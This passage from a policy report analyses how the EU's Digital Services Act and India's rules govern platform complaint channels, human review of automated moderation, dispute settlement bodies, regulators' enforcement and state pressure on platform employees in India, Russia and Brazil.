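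One of SFLC.in's interviewees thought the committees should publish at least their decisions on questions of policy, with personal data removed. That would let users see how the committees reason and let companies follow earlier rulings. To learn whether complainants get a remedy, the public would also need a count of orders by platform and type of relief, and some check with users that the platforms had carried out the orders.

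## Which parts of the EU system must be human?

An online platform in the EU may let software decide whether a reported post stays up and write the explanation that users receive. The DSA requires people at only two points in the platform's own dealings with users. The platform must give users a means of contact that is not wholly automated, and qualified staff must supervise its decisions on complaints. Lawyers disagree about whether those staff must look at each complaint.

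### From the first message to the regulator

Suppose Asha, the physiotherapist with the faked picture, lives in Lyon instead of Nagpur. She can start by writing to the network's point of contact for users. Under Recital 43 of the DSA, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, the network can offer a phone number, an email address, a form or a chatbot (Council of the European Union, 2022). It can put the chatbot first if it tells Asha that she is not talking to a person and lets her choose one instead. But Article 12 sets no deadline, and the network has probably met its duty if an employee just sends her to the reporting form.

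Article 16 requires the network to have that form. Anyone may use it, even without an account. Asha must explain why the picture is illegal, give its exact web address and her own name and email address, and confirm that she is acting in good faith. The network must acknowledge her notice and tell her what it decides. It must act in a "timely" manner, but the DSA has no equivalent of India's two-hour limit. Software may handle the notice from start to finish, as long as the network tells her.

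If the network takes the picture down, Article 17 requires it to send the man who posted it a statement of reasons. The statement must give the action taken, the facts and the law or contract term the network relied on, whether it used software, and how he can challenge the decision. Software can write this statement too. The network doesn't have to send one to bulk senders of deceptive advertising, or to users whose contact details it doesn't have. If an authority ordered the removal, Article 9 generally requires the network to tell the user about the order and the reasons for it. Under these rules, the Delhi man whose Instagram video disappeared could have demanded an explanation whether the network or an authority had decided to remove it.

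Suppose instead that the software rejects Asha's notice. Article 20 gives her at least six months to make an internal complaint, free of charge and without having to cite any law. The man would have the same right if the network had removed his post, reduced its visibility, suspended his account or cut off his advertising income. If a complaint shows that the decision was wrong, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. It must also give reasons for its answer. Article 20(6) requires staff to supervise decisions on complaints.

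Asha can also take the dispute to any certified dispute settlement body that handles such cases, without first making an internal complaint. Under Article 21, a national regulator certifies these bodies for up to five years if they are independent of both platforms and users. She pays nothing or a nominal fee, and the platform pays the body's charges if she wins. The body has 90 days to decide, or 180 in very complex cases. Its decision does not bind the platform, whereas a network in India must comply with an order of the Grievance Appellate Committee.

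The DSA assumes that a human decides these disputes, though it does not expressly require it. Article 21 regulates how a body pays its "members", and Recital 59 calls for the natural persons in charge of resolving disputes to be independent. A body could probably use software to prepare a case, but letting software decide it would be hard to reconcile with either passage.

Article 53 allows users, or an organisation acting for them, to complain to the regulator in their own country, which the DSA calls the Digital Services Coordinator. That regulator may pass the complaint to its counterpart in the country where the company is established. The complaint must allege a breach of the DSA. Asha could report that the network had ignored her notice or had no working complaint system, but it is not the regulator's role to decide whether the face is hers. She can sue at any stage.

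People without accounts have a slightly weaker position before the regulator. Articles 20 and 21 expressly include anyone who has submitted a notice, while Article 53 refers only to recipients of the service. But the definition of a recipient is broad and covers people who use a service to look for information, so Asha probably became one when she opened the link to see the picture.

### The posts that face the authorities

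Article 11 requires every intermediary to have an electronic point of contact for national authorities and the European Commission. The intermediary must publish the languages it accepts there, but the contact needs no physical location. Article 12, which covers contact with users, bans relying solely on automated tools. Article 11 has no such ban, so users have a clearer right to reach a human than regulators do.

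One legal representative can act for several companies from outside the EU. Article 13 requires each company to give its representative enough power and money to cooperate with the authorities and comply with their decisions, so a firm that only forwards letters would not qualify.

The only posts the DSA requires individual employees to hold are in the compliance function, which Article 41 requires the largest platforms and search engines to have. The head of this function must be an independent senior manager who reports directly to the company's management body, and the company cannot remove the head without that body's approval. Compliance officers monitor the company's risk assessments, audits and general compliance, but do not decide users' complaints. The company must give the head's name to the Commission and the regulator, but does not have to publish it. Article 41 makes the management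 body accountable for these arrangements. Unlike India's rules, which make the chief compliance officer liable for the company's breaches, it does not make the head personally liable.

### Which services owe which duties

A user's options depend on the kind of service and its size.

| Duty (DSA article) | Who can use it | Which services owe it | Required human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact point for users (12) | Users | All intermediaries | A channel that is not wholly automated |
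| Notice of illegal content (16) | Anyone | All hosts | None |
| Statement of reasons (17) | The user whose content or account the host restricts | All hosts | None |
| Internal complaint (20) | That user, or anyone who submitted a notice | Online platforms, except micro and small firms | Supervision by qualified staff |
| Dispute settlement (21) | The same people | The same platforms | Assumed, but not expressly required |
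| Contact point for authorities (11) | Authorities | All intermediaries | None |
| Legal representative (13) | Authorities | Intermediaries with no EU establishment | A person or a firm |
| Compliance function (41) | Management and authorities | Very large platforms and search engines | Officers, led by a senior manager |

The EU's general definition of a small firm is one with fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. A platform that outgrows this definition has twelve months before it needs a complaint system. The exemption does not apply, however few people a platform employs, if the Commission has designated it as very large, which means it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

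If the picture appeared on a local forum with eight employees, Asha could still demand a decision on her notice, but not an internal review of that decision. Software could reject the notice, and nobody at the forum would have to look at the picture. A cloud storage company of any size must likewise explain why it has closed a customer's account, but it does not have to offer a complaint system because it does not spread content to the public.

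### Does a person have to read the complaint?

Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide complaints under the "supervision" of qualified staff and "not solely" by automated means. On one reading, a person must examine every complaint. Software may find the relevant rule and suggest an answer, but an employee must look at Asha's picture before the network replies.

On the other reading, staff oversee a largely automated process. Software compares the picture with Asha's profile photograph again and rejects her complaint. Employees set the software's rules, check a sample of its decisions and correct it when they find a pattern of mistakes. If they check one complaint in fifty, the chance that somebody will see hers is 2%.

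The legal scholars Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman defended the second reading in Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024). They argue that "supervision" leaves room for a high-level human role. They also rely on Recital 58, which requires complaint-handling systems that are "subject to human review where automated means are used". They point out that "subject to human review" grammatically describes the systems, not the individual complaints.

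They are right about the grammar of the recital. But EU courts use recitals to interpret articles, not to override them, and Article 20(6) refers to the reasoned decisions that the platform sends to complainants under Article 20(5). If software alone rejected Asha's complaint while an employee checked somebody else's, the network decided her case solely by automated means, in the ordinary sense of the words.

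The second reading also gives "not solely" little effect. People write the rules for all moderation software and train it on human judgements, so if that were enough, no complaint system would ever be solely automated. Checking a sample of decisions is a more serious form of oversight, but the network would still send most complainants an answer that no person had contributed to.

The best textual argument for the second reading comes from an earlier law, the EU's 2019 Copyright Directive. It makes platforms' decisions to remove or block uploaded works "subject to human review" when users complain. The DSA's drafters could have used the same wording for complaint decisions but chose "supervision", which suggests they wanted to give platforms some freedom in how they involve staff.

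Other parts of the DSA suggest a larger role for humans. Article 16 allows automated decisions on notices if the platform discloses them, but Article 20 restricts automation at the complaint stage. Article 42 requires the largest platforms to report how many people they assign to content moderation, including complaints, for each official EU language. A count by language would be unnecessary if a few engineers supervised the software, though it might be useful if supervisors checked samples.

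Read as a whole, the text seems to require a person to contribute to each complaint decision, but not to investigate every case from the beginning. An employee could approve a suggested answer to an obvious spam complaint in seconds. In Asha's case, the employee would need to see both photographs and have the authority to reject the software's answer.

### Can platforms afford it?

Griffin and Stallman doubt that people could review every complaint properly. They cite YouTube's removal of 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months, and argue that even the small share that users contest would overwhelm any realistic workforce.

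The number of complaints now looks more manageable than that. Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years* reports the Commission's count of 165 million contested moderation decisions over two years. If a person spent two minutes on each, the platforms together would need about 1,700 full-time reviewers working 1,600 hours a year. At ten minutes each, they would need about 8,600. Griffin and Stallman themselves put Facebook's moderators at 15,000 worldwide. These estimates ignore the difficulty of covering 24 official languages, and more people might complain if they expected a human to read their complaint, but the task does not look impossible.

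Their concern about the quality of review is harder to answer. Moderators often work under demanding quotas for poor pay, and people tend to defer to a computer's suggestion. A reviewer with twenty seconds for Asha's complaint might simply accept the software's finding of no match. Griffin and Stallman would prefer a smaller, better-paid group of experts to study representative samples, using software that shows what triggered each decision. They would also let most people speak to a human if they lose an account altogether, except in cases such as spam and duplicate accounts.

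Those samples could prevent many future mistakes, but they would help Asha only if her case was among them. Platforms can review both samples and individual complaints, and Article 20(4) gives complainants a claim to have wrong decisions in their own cases reversed. If reviewers do poor work because they are hurried, that is a reason to give them more time rather than to remove them.

Data protection law may require a human even if the second reading is correct, because the DSA leaves that law intact. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Closing the account through which somebody runs a business could well have such an effect. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that an automated credit score can be such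 a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Having a person nominally approve an automated decision may therefore not be enough.

If the platform justifies such a decision as necessary for its contract with the user, the GDPR gives the user a right to human intervention. The platform could instead argue that the DSA authorises automated moderation and contains the safeguards the GDPR requires. Article 20(6) is one of those safeguards, so a court would still have to decide what it means.

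### Guidance and rulings since 2025

In January 2026, Arimont, a member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission how it reviews and enforces the ban on deciding complaints solely by automated means (*Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, 2026). The Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, replied in February. According to MLex's *Very large platforms' user reporting actively monitored, EU commission says* (2026), she said that the Commission was monitoring how the largest platforms carry out their reporting and redress duties, and pointed to continuing action against Facebook, Instagram and X. MLex's summary does not mention any answer on how much human review Article 20(6) requires.

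German judges have begun to interpret the DSA's rules on complaint channels, but on points other than who must handle the complaints. In July 2026, the higher regional court in Bamberg (OLG Bamberg) ruled in *Meldebutton „Problem mit einem Produkt“ verstößt gegen DSA* (2026) that a report button labelled "problem with a product" breached the Act. The ruling concerned how easily users can report content. A platform that relies mainly on software to handle complaints can therefore still defend its practice with Griffin and Stallman's argument, although a regulator or court may disagree.

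### Fines and safe harbour

A platform that breaks Article 20 can face a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission can fine the very large platforms, and national regulators can fine the others. The first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for breaches of transparency duties rather than complaint duties, according to Slaughter and May's *Digital regulation essentials*.

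Users can also claim compensation under Article 54 for losses they suffer from a breach of the DSA. Consumer associations can seek court orders. OLG Bamberg held in *Zugänglichkeit von De-Personalisierungsoptionen und Meldeverfahren auf sehr großen Online-Plattformen* (2026) that supervision by public authorities does not prevent these associations from suing.

Breaching the DSA's duties does not affect safe harbour, since Recital 41 describes them as independent of the question of liability. A European network with a poor complaint system may be fined repeatedly and remain immune from lawsuits over its users' posts, whereas an Indian intermediary that misses a deadline loses its immunity.

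A host can still lose its immunity over a particular post. If Asha's notice made it obvious that the picture was illegal and the network left it up, she could sue over that picture, but the network would keep its immunity for its users' other posts.

A host can also lose its protection by taking too active a role. On 16 June 2026, the EU's Court of Justice held that a host's role must be neutral, meaning technical, automatic and passive. According to Simkins' *Algorithmic control over user uploads can remove hosting safe harbour*, an operator that controls the stored information falls outside the exemption even if, because of automation, it does not know what the information is. According to Dreyfus' *Online platform liability and algorithms* (2026), recommending posts by algorithm does not by itself remove the protection, and a claimant must still prove liability under the ordinary law.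 The quality of the operator's complaint system does not affect the test.

Because the sanction does not depend on liability for posts, it can also protect people whose posts a platform wrongly removes. If the network deletes a lawful cartoon and ignores the cartoonist's complaint, it breaches the DSA, as it would by ignoring Asha's. In India, the network would not lose its safe harbour for wrongly deleting the cartoon. A cautious European platform still has some reason to delete too much, because it can lose its immunity only over a post that it leaves up.

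## Do the EU's complaint channels correct platforms' mistakes?

The EU's complaint channels correct many mistakes. In the second half of 2025, the largest platforms reversed about 17.7 million of their own decisions after users complained. The evidence is much less encouraging for people like Asha, who want a platform to take down somebody else's post, and for people who go to an outside body after the platform rejects their complaint.

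### Seventeen million reversals

The DSA requires platforms to publish complaint figures in a common format. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, an analysis on Kieran Maynard's website, adds up what the very large platforms reported for July to December 2025. The platforms disclosed the outcome of 45.3 million internal complaints and had reversed the original decision, wholly or partly, in 39.1% of them.

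The companies reported these figures themselves, and the totals are rough. Services define a complaint differently, and some report advertising separately, so the analyst had to combine the numbers. The 45.3 million excludes Google Search because Google gave no outcomes for its 17.8 million complaints.

| Service | Complaints, July to December 2025 | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search | 17.8 million | Not disclosed |
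| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 515,000 | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 427,000 | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 131,000 | 11.8% |

A high reversal rate can mean that a platform corrects its mistakes well or that it makes a lot of them. Suppose platforms A, B and C each receive 1,000 complaints. At A, 400 complaints are justified and reviewers find them all, so A reports a rate of 40%. At B, 400 are also justified, but hurried reviewers find only 100. C made better decisions in the first place, so only 100 complaints are justified, and reviewers find them all. B and C both report 10%, even though B wrongly rejected 300 complaints and C made no such errors.

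YouTube's rate could therefore be 9.6% because it decides well the first time or because it rarely admits a mistake. To find out, someone outside YouTube would have to re-examine a sample of the complaints it rejected.

Sellers win 93.5% of their complaints to SHEIN, so the first decisions can't have involved much checking. For example, software may remove a listing because a document seems to be missing, and staff may restore it when the seller points to the document. The system corrects the mistake, but the seller loses sales in the meantime. The rate also leaves out sellers who had equally good cases but did not complain.

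### Complainants whom platforms stop answering

Article 23 of the DSA lets a platform temporarily suspend processing of complaints from someone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded ones. The platform must warn the person first and judge each case individually. According to *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, platforms imposed 1.65 million such suspensions in the half-year, 1.52 million of them at YouTube. They imposed only 438 for unfounded reports of other people's content.

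YouTube was therefore suspending about 8,200 complainants a day, or roughly one for every five complaints it received. Many may be spammers who appeal automatically whenever they lose a channel, and ignoring them leaves more time for other people's complaints. But YouTube decides which complaints are unfounded. If its reviewers are like those at network B, a creator could have several good complaints rejected, and YouTube could then cite those rejections as a reason to ignore her next one. She could still go to an outside body or a court.

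### How many people would it take to read them?

If a person spent one minute on each of TikTok's 15.4 million complaints, the work would take about 257,000 hours. A full-time reviewer who works 900 hours in half a year would get through 54,000 complaints, so TikTok would need some 285 reviewers. At five minutes each, it would need about 1,430. (With the shorter 1,600-hour year used earlier for all platforms together, the numbers would be about 320 and 1,600.)

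These figures are minimums, since they leave out training, quality checks and keeping speakers of 24 languages available for complaints. But even if these needs doubled the larger figure, TikTok would need fewer than 3,000 people, about a fifth of the number of moderators Griffin and Stallman gave for Facebook.

TikTok would need only 95 reviewers if they spent twenty seconds on each complaint, which is barely enough time to open the post. A reasonably serious review would require about 1,300 more. A company of TikTok's size can afford their salaries, so if its reviewers are hurried, the volume of complaints is not a sufficient excuse.

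### A test with 301 posts

Companies' totals cannot show whether a particular rejection was wrong. *Rights without reach*, by HateAid, a German organisation that advises victims of online abuse, comes closer because HateAid's lawyers assessed the posts before it complained. Between April 2024 and July 2025, HateAid reported 301 posts on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X that its lawyers considered highly likely to be illegal, such as incitement to hatred, insults and defamation. When platforms left posts up, it made 134 internal complaints and brought 50 cases before outside dispute settlement bodies.

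The platforms removed 44% of the posts after a simple report in 2024 and 47% in 2025. The success rate of internal complaints fell from 24% to 7.2%.

| Platform | Complaints that succeeded, 2024 | Complaints that succeeded, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 37.5% | 6% |
| Instagram | 33% | None |
| TikTok | 19% | None |
| X | 18% | 21% |

YouTube is missing from the table because it removed nothing after a complaint. HateAid found that the platform offered no complaint procedure for reported comments.

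Facebook answered HateAid's complaints faster in 2025 than in 2024, but its answers were worse. In 2024 it took more than seven days to answer half of the complaints, and in 2025 it answered 94% within three days. Meta had loosened its rules on hateful conduct in January 2025, which might explain why its staff objected to less. That does not excuse the worse answers, because a change in Meta's rules does not make an illegal post legal.

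HateAid also doubts that people were reading the complaints. In 2024, TikTok answered 76% of them after exactly thirty minutes. Over the whole period, X answered 88% within an hour. Regular half-hour intervals could also come from a system that releases human decisions in batches, and X mentions human oversight of all complaints in its transparency report. The timings give a regulator good reason to request the companies' staffing records, but they do not prove a breach of Article 20(6).

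After all reports, complaints and outside cases, platforms had removed 57% of the posts. HateAid warns that its results are not representative. It made only about thirteen complaints per platform per year on average, so two or three different answers could change a rate substantially. It also chose the posts, and a court might regard some of the insults as permissible opinion. HateAid campaigns for victims and for stricter enforcement, so it has an interest in finding that platforms remove too little. Still, its lawyers' judgement is unlikely to explain the fall to zero on two platforms, because they applied the same standard in both years.

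The 7.2% and the 39.1% in the platforms' filings cover different kinds of complaints. HateAid always asked for someone else's post to be removed. The filings also include sellers who want their listings back and users who want their videos restored, and they do not show how these complaints compare with requests for removal. Asha's complaint is much more like HateAid's.

### People who give up on the form

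HateAid's staff are lawyers who know which reporting route to use. Platforms owe the fullest duties to people who report content as illegal under Article 16, but HateAid found that platforms made this route harder to use than the ordinary one for reporting a breach of their own rules. On Facebook, reporting an illegal threat took at least fifteen clicks, compared with five for reporting the same threat as a breach of the rules.

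*Between Click and Consequence*, a 2025 study by Das NETTZ, a Berlin nonprofit that works against online hate, tested how ordinary users cope with platforms' reporting forms. The researchers showed 2,040 social media users in Germany comments that courts had ruled criminal and asked them to report the comments through imitations of the forms on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. Of those who chose the DSA route, 27% gave up before the end, compared with 4% of those who reported a breach of the platform's rules.

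About a third of those who gave up said they no longer knew how to continue, and about a quarter felt overwhelmed by the options. In separate interviews, some people worried about getting into trouble themselves. A 29-year-old woman who had to sign a declaration said she would be afraid of doing something illegal by reporting a post.

Few participants chose the DSA route (about 9% on the imitation Meta forms, 11% on X's and 2% on TikTok's). The published percentages imply that only about 150 of the 2,040 took it and about 40 of those gave up, so the 27% is a rough figure. Participants chose their own route, so those who took the DSA one may have been more hesitant or more conscientious than the rest. The real forms may lose even more people, because they ask for a name and other personal data and the imitations did not.

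Users who report content through the simpler form can unknowingly lose the chance to appeal. According to HateAid, X allowed no internal complaint when it refused to act on a report made under its own rules, though the DSA requires platforms to allow one.

### Why outside bodies nearly always side with the user

Platforms reported 14,989 disputes before outside bodies in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints with a known outcome. The bodies decided 7,770 of them and ruled against the platform in 85.5% of those decisions. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* suggests the rate is high because either only strong cases get this far or platforms are too lenient with themselves. Another explanation is that many of these are default decisions, which a body makes for the user because the platform did not supply the material needed for a review.

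Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute settlement body in Ireland, covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. When it accepts a case, it asks the platform for the disputed content. If the platform doesn't provide it within thirty days, the centre may decide for the user by default. The centre's *Transparency Report* records more than 10,200 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026.

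| Appeals Centre Europe's decisions | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| For the user by default | 7,378 | 72% |
| For the user after a review of the content | 1,714 | 17% |
| For the platform after a review of the content | 1,193 | 12% |

Users won 88% of all decisions, but only 59% of those in which the centre saw the content. The 85.5% in the platforms' filings is probably inflated in the same way. If 65% of those decisions were defaults, which platforms lose automatically, and platforms lost 59% of the rest, the total would be almost exactly 85.5%, even if users often had a weak case.

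The share of real reviews depends heavily on what the user wants.

| What the user wanted | Cases the centre accepted | Cases decided after a review | Platform's decision overturned on review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A suspended account back | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| A removed post back | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Somebody else's post removed | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |

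The centre can often review a post that is still online by following the user's link, but for a suspended account it needs the platform to send the content. Meta did so in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 suspension cases. The centre reports that platforms sometimes say they cannot find the content, or send the user's profile description instead.

The 59% is not an error rate for platforms either. Platforms may send the centre the cases they expect to win, which would make them look better than they are. Many of the users who bring cases are also professionals. Three civil society groups brought more than 1,000 of the cases about posts left online, and the centre sided with them 68% of the time. One of them, the Slovak group digiQ, won 84% of its reviewed cases, mostly about hate speech in Slovak that platforms' filters had missed or nobody had assessed. This is useful evidence that moderation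 in Slovak is weak, but groups like digiQ pick posts that clearly break the rules, which raises their win rate.

The gap is smaller at User Rights, a dispute settlement body in Berlin. According to its 2025 figures in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, it found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases and in 72.1% of the cases with a substantive legal review. Where it needed a platform to hand over restricted content, it made 66% of its decisions without full information, and nearly all of those favoured the user.

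A default decision formally favours the European user, whereas the Indian committee closes such appeals. But the body does not decide whether the suspension was fair, so the user has no reasons to show the platform or a judge, and the platform does not have to comply with the decision.

### Whether platforms carry out the decisions

User Rights asks platforms what they did after each decision. The final outcome matched User Rights' recommendation in nearly 90% of cases at TikTok and about 13% at Meta. These figures include cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform, so nothing had to change. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and fewer than 7% at Meta.

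In 2024, TikTok and Meta's Instagram carried out every decision by User Rights in HateAid's small sample. Either Meta later became less cooperative or HateAid's first cases were unusually clear.

Appeals Centre Europe has less information, because platforms do not consistently tell it what they have done. After more than 1,000 decisions on the three civil society groups' cases, it knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out. Some individuals' complaints did lead to action. A Czech photographer complained in December 2025 that Facebook had removed an artistic nude with the nipples blurred, as Meta's rules require. The centre disagreed with Meta, which restored the photo in March. In another case, the centre found that a video with an AI voice dubbed over a real newsreader broke TikTok's rules, but the video was still online in mid-April 2026.

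User Rights also gets platforms to change decisions without ruling on the cases itself. It sends the user's explanation to the platform at the start, and in 35.8% of completed cases the platform changed its decision at that point. The same thing seems to have happened to SH in India, whose YouTube channel came back four days after his appeal. More than half of User Rights' cases ended this way at one platform, but only about 2% did at another.

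Some cases stall because of the body rather than the platform. Half of HateAid's 50 cases were still undecided after 90 days, the normal limit. ADROIT in Malta decided none of its eleven cases, and RTR in Austria decided one of fourteen. Of the 25 cases that ended, the bodies confirmed that the post was illegal in 20, and platforms then removed 13 of those posts.

The outcome of a complaint depends on which body reviews it as well as on the strength of the case. Appeals Centre Europe checks only whether a platform followed its own rules, and it excludes impersonation. Asha could ask it whether the picture broke the platform's rules on nudity, but not whether publishing a faked picture of her was illegal. For that she would need a body such as User Rights, which examines illegal content on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn.

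Platforms pay the dispute bodies' charges, and users choose which body to go to, so a body that often finds for users can expect more cases and more income. Article 21 forbids linking the pay of a body's members to the outcome, which protects individual cases better than it prevents a general tendency to favour users. Thomas Hughes, Appeals Centre Europe's chief executive, is making the case for his own organisation when he calls the right to outside review a sleeping giant in *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (2026). He was also the founding director of the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, and their co-authors work for Tremau, a company that sells moderation software and advice.

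Both organisations nevertheless publish figures that weaken their headline results. The 59% and the 72.1% are better guides than the totals, and both suggest that platforms got a large share of the independently reviewed contested cases wrong.

### What regulators have done

The DSA relies on regulators to make platforms run these channels properly, and the regulators have been slow. HateAid sent them seven complaints about platforms, mostly in Germany. In several cases, it waited six or seven months to learn that its complaint had gone to Ireland, where many large platforms have their European base. The German regulator's DSA office had 24 staff.

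The main result so far is the Commission's preliminary view, reached in October 2025, that Meta's Facebook and Instagram did not let users explain why they were challenging a decision or provide evidence. Under such a system, Asha could have told Instagram it was wrong but could not have attached the photograph that proved it. The reversal figures for late 2025 presumably include some complaints that reviewers decided without hearing the complainant's side.

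On 30 November 2026, the Commission accepted Meta's promises to fix this, made them legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. According to EUbusiness' *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content* (2026), complainants will get a text box and can attach up to three files. Users will reach the form for reporting illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, and Meta will remove prompts that urge them to consult a lawyer first.

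These changes address the problems that das NETTZ and HateAid found with the forms. But the commitments that EUbusiness lists do not cover who or what decides complaints, how accurate the decisions are, or Meta's duty to send content to outside bodies. Meta could keep every commitment and still reject 94% of complaints like HateAid's, even though it would have better evidence.

The Commission closed this part of the case without a fine, two years and seven months after opening it. The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) reports that these are the first commitments the Commission has accepted from Meta under the DSA, and that the rest of the investigation continues. Three days later, the Commission published *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), which concerns scam advertisements and includes the complaint that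 Meta gave users inadequate tools for reporting scams. Meta can still reply before the Commission makes a final decision.

Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, is investigating X's complaint procedures, and most of the public record so far concerns attempts to stop it. X argued in the Irish High Court that the regulator was exceeding its powers in how it handled users' complaints, and lost in October, according to The Irish Times' *Elon Musk’s ‘X’ loses High Court challenge handling of complaints* (2026). In November, the court also rejected a challenge by X's owner to the decision to investigate, The Irish Times' *High Court rejects Elon Musk’s ‘lead’ challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigation* (2026) reports. The judge intended the ruling as a lead judgment for the related cases. The court has lifted its stay on the investigation, according to Irish Legal News' *High Court*,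 so the regulator can continue.

The Irish media regulator believes that Elon Musk, who owns X, has "decisive influence" over the company (The Irish Times, *Irish media regulator believes Elon Musk has 'decisive influence' over X*, 2026). Under EU competition law, authorities use the same test to hold an owner liable along with the company.

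## What happens to the people who hold these posts?

An employer may give the people who hold these posts a title but no power to change its decisions, and the state may threaten them to make the employer obey. Police and judges in India, Russia and Brazil have summoned or threatened technology companies' local employees, some of whom held no official post. The best evidence on how much power employers give such people comes from older laws on data protection and banking.

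### Twitter's vacant posts in India

India's heavier duties for large platforms took effect on 26 May 2021. Two days earlier, a special unit of the Delhi police visited two Twitter offices to serve a notice on the company, and on 31 May officers questioned its country head, Manish Maheshwari, according to NDTV. Twitter had labelled a post by a ruling party spokesman "manipulated media", and the police wanted to know why. Twitter said it was worried about its staff and "intimidation tactics by the police". The government replied that the company should "stop beating around the bush" and comply with the law, The Quint reported.

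Twitter was slow to fill the three posts that the new rules required. According to Twitter's *Document filed on behalf of Respondent No.2* (2021), a submission to the Delhi High Court, the company made one man both interim nodal contact and interim resident grievance officer, and published his details as grievance officer on 29 May. He gave up both posts on 21 June. The filing gives no reason, but it records that Twitter had been asking the ministry to clarify the officers' liability. Twitter engaged an interim chief compliance officer through a contractor from 6 July.

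That month the government told the court that Twitter had lost its immunity for users' posts (JURIST, *India government*, 2021). *Delhi High Court Expresses Displeasure Over Non-Complaince of IT Rules by Twitter* (Bano, 2021) reports that on 28 July the judge objected to the new compliance officer, because the rules call for a senior employee and the officer had sworn that he was not an employee. Twitter explained that it had used a contractor to save time. It employed him directly from 4 August, and the government accepted that the company now complied.

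The company had taken ten weeks to fill the posts with employees. The new compliance officer was also the resident grievance officer, according to The Statesman. He therefore ruled on users' complaints and was personally liable if the company broke the rules, which gave him a strong reason to delete anything doubtful.

Meanwhile, police in the state of Uttar Pradesh were pursuing Maheshwari over a user's video of an assault on an elderly Muslim man. He told the Karnataka High Court that he ran advertising and sales and was not on the board. When he offered to answer questions by video, the police sent a second notice, under a different section of the criminal procedure code, requiring him to appear. The court quashed that notice on 23 July. The judge called it an arm-twisting measure issued in bad faith and found that the police had produced nothing to suggest Maheshwari was involved, The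 Leaflet reported. The police could still question him by video, at his office or at home.

Maheshwari held none of the three posts. Leaving them empty did not protect Twitter's staff, because the police went to the most visible employee instead. A nodal contact with a proper mandate might have spared him, because answering the police would have been that person's job.

Sarkar and colleagues also warned that a company is less likely to contest a government order it thinks is too broad, or to negotiate a narrower one, if the police can arrest its compliance officer. They expected companies to hand over data stored abroad without making the government use the treaties that normally govern such requests.

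The liability also makes the job unattractive. Privacy Mode, an Indian research project that lists Google among its supporters, interviewed companies and surveyed technology workers in mid-2021. Every social media and news organisation in the study described the officers' personal liability as a financial and legal cost, and the researchers noted that compliance officers remained liable after leaving the post. The industry had an interest in complaining, but Twitter's trouble keeping an interim officer is consistent with the complaint.

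### Russia and the voting app

In Russia, officials threatened employees to get a political app removed during an election. Supporters of Alexei Navalny, the jailed opposition leader, had made the app, which recommended the candidates most likely to beat the ruling party. The internet regulator ordered Apple and Google to disable it on 19 August 2021 and threatened them with large fines on 16 September, according to Meduza (2021). Both companies removed the app on 17 September, the first day of voting.

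A person close to Google told Bloomberg that Russian officials had threatened to imprison the company's local employees (Henry Meyer, 2021, *Apple and Google's removal of opposition voting app in Russia draws ire*). The *New York Times* reported that the authorities had named particular members of staff. The *Washington Post* later found that agents had gone to the home of a senior Google executive, and that after Google moved her to a hotel, the same agents followed her there and told her that her time was running out. AppleInsider's *Russian agents threatened Apple and Google employees over protest vote apps* reports that she had 24 hours to get the opposition voting app removed or go to prison, and that Google had booked the hotel under an assumed name. The Kremlin's spokesman welcomed the removal and called the app illegal.

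Google had resisted the regulator's order for four weeks, but it complied within about a day of the threat to named people. That December, Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that Russia's fines on internet companies for failing to remove content in 2021 totalled at least 187 million roubles ($2.5 million), a trivial sum for companies of this size.

The executive's exposure did not come from a law about official posts. In June 2021 Russia's parliament had passed a law requiring foreign sites with more than 500,000 daily Russian users to open a local office, but it applied only from January 2022. The regulator listed 13 companies that had to comply, so the law would have put more people in her position. On paper it resembled the Indian and European laws. It also required companies to publish a feedback form for Russian citizens and organisations, according to Global Voices' *What does Russia's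 new "hostage-taking" law mean for social media companies?* (2022). Human Rights Watch warned that other countries' rules on local representatives could lead to similar censorship.

A Russian court fined Google 7.2 billion roubles ($112 million) for failing to remove content, bailiffs seized its Russian unit's bank account, and in May 2022 Google said the unit could no longer pay its staff, according to David Meyer (2022), in *Google just declared bankruptcy in Russia*. The unit filed for bankruptcy in June 2022. Google kept Search, YouTube and its other free services available to Russians, but it no longer had local employees whom the state could threaten.

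### Brazil and X's missing representative

Brazil's dispute with X (formerly Twitter) produced the best case for requiring a local representative and one of the clearest examples of its dangers. In his vote on the case, Moraes (2024), a justice of Brazil's Supreme Court, writes that the dispute began on 7 August 2024, when he ordered X to block the accounts of nine people under investigation, including a teenager, within two hours of being notified. Google and Meta carried out similar orders on time, but X did not.

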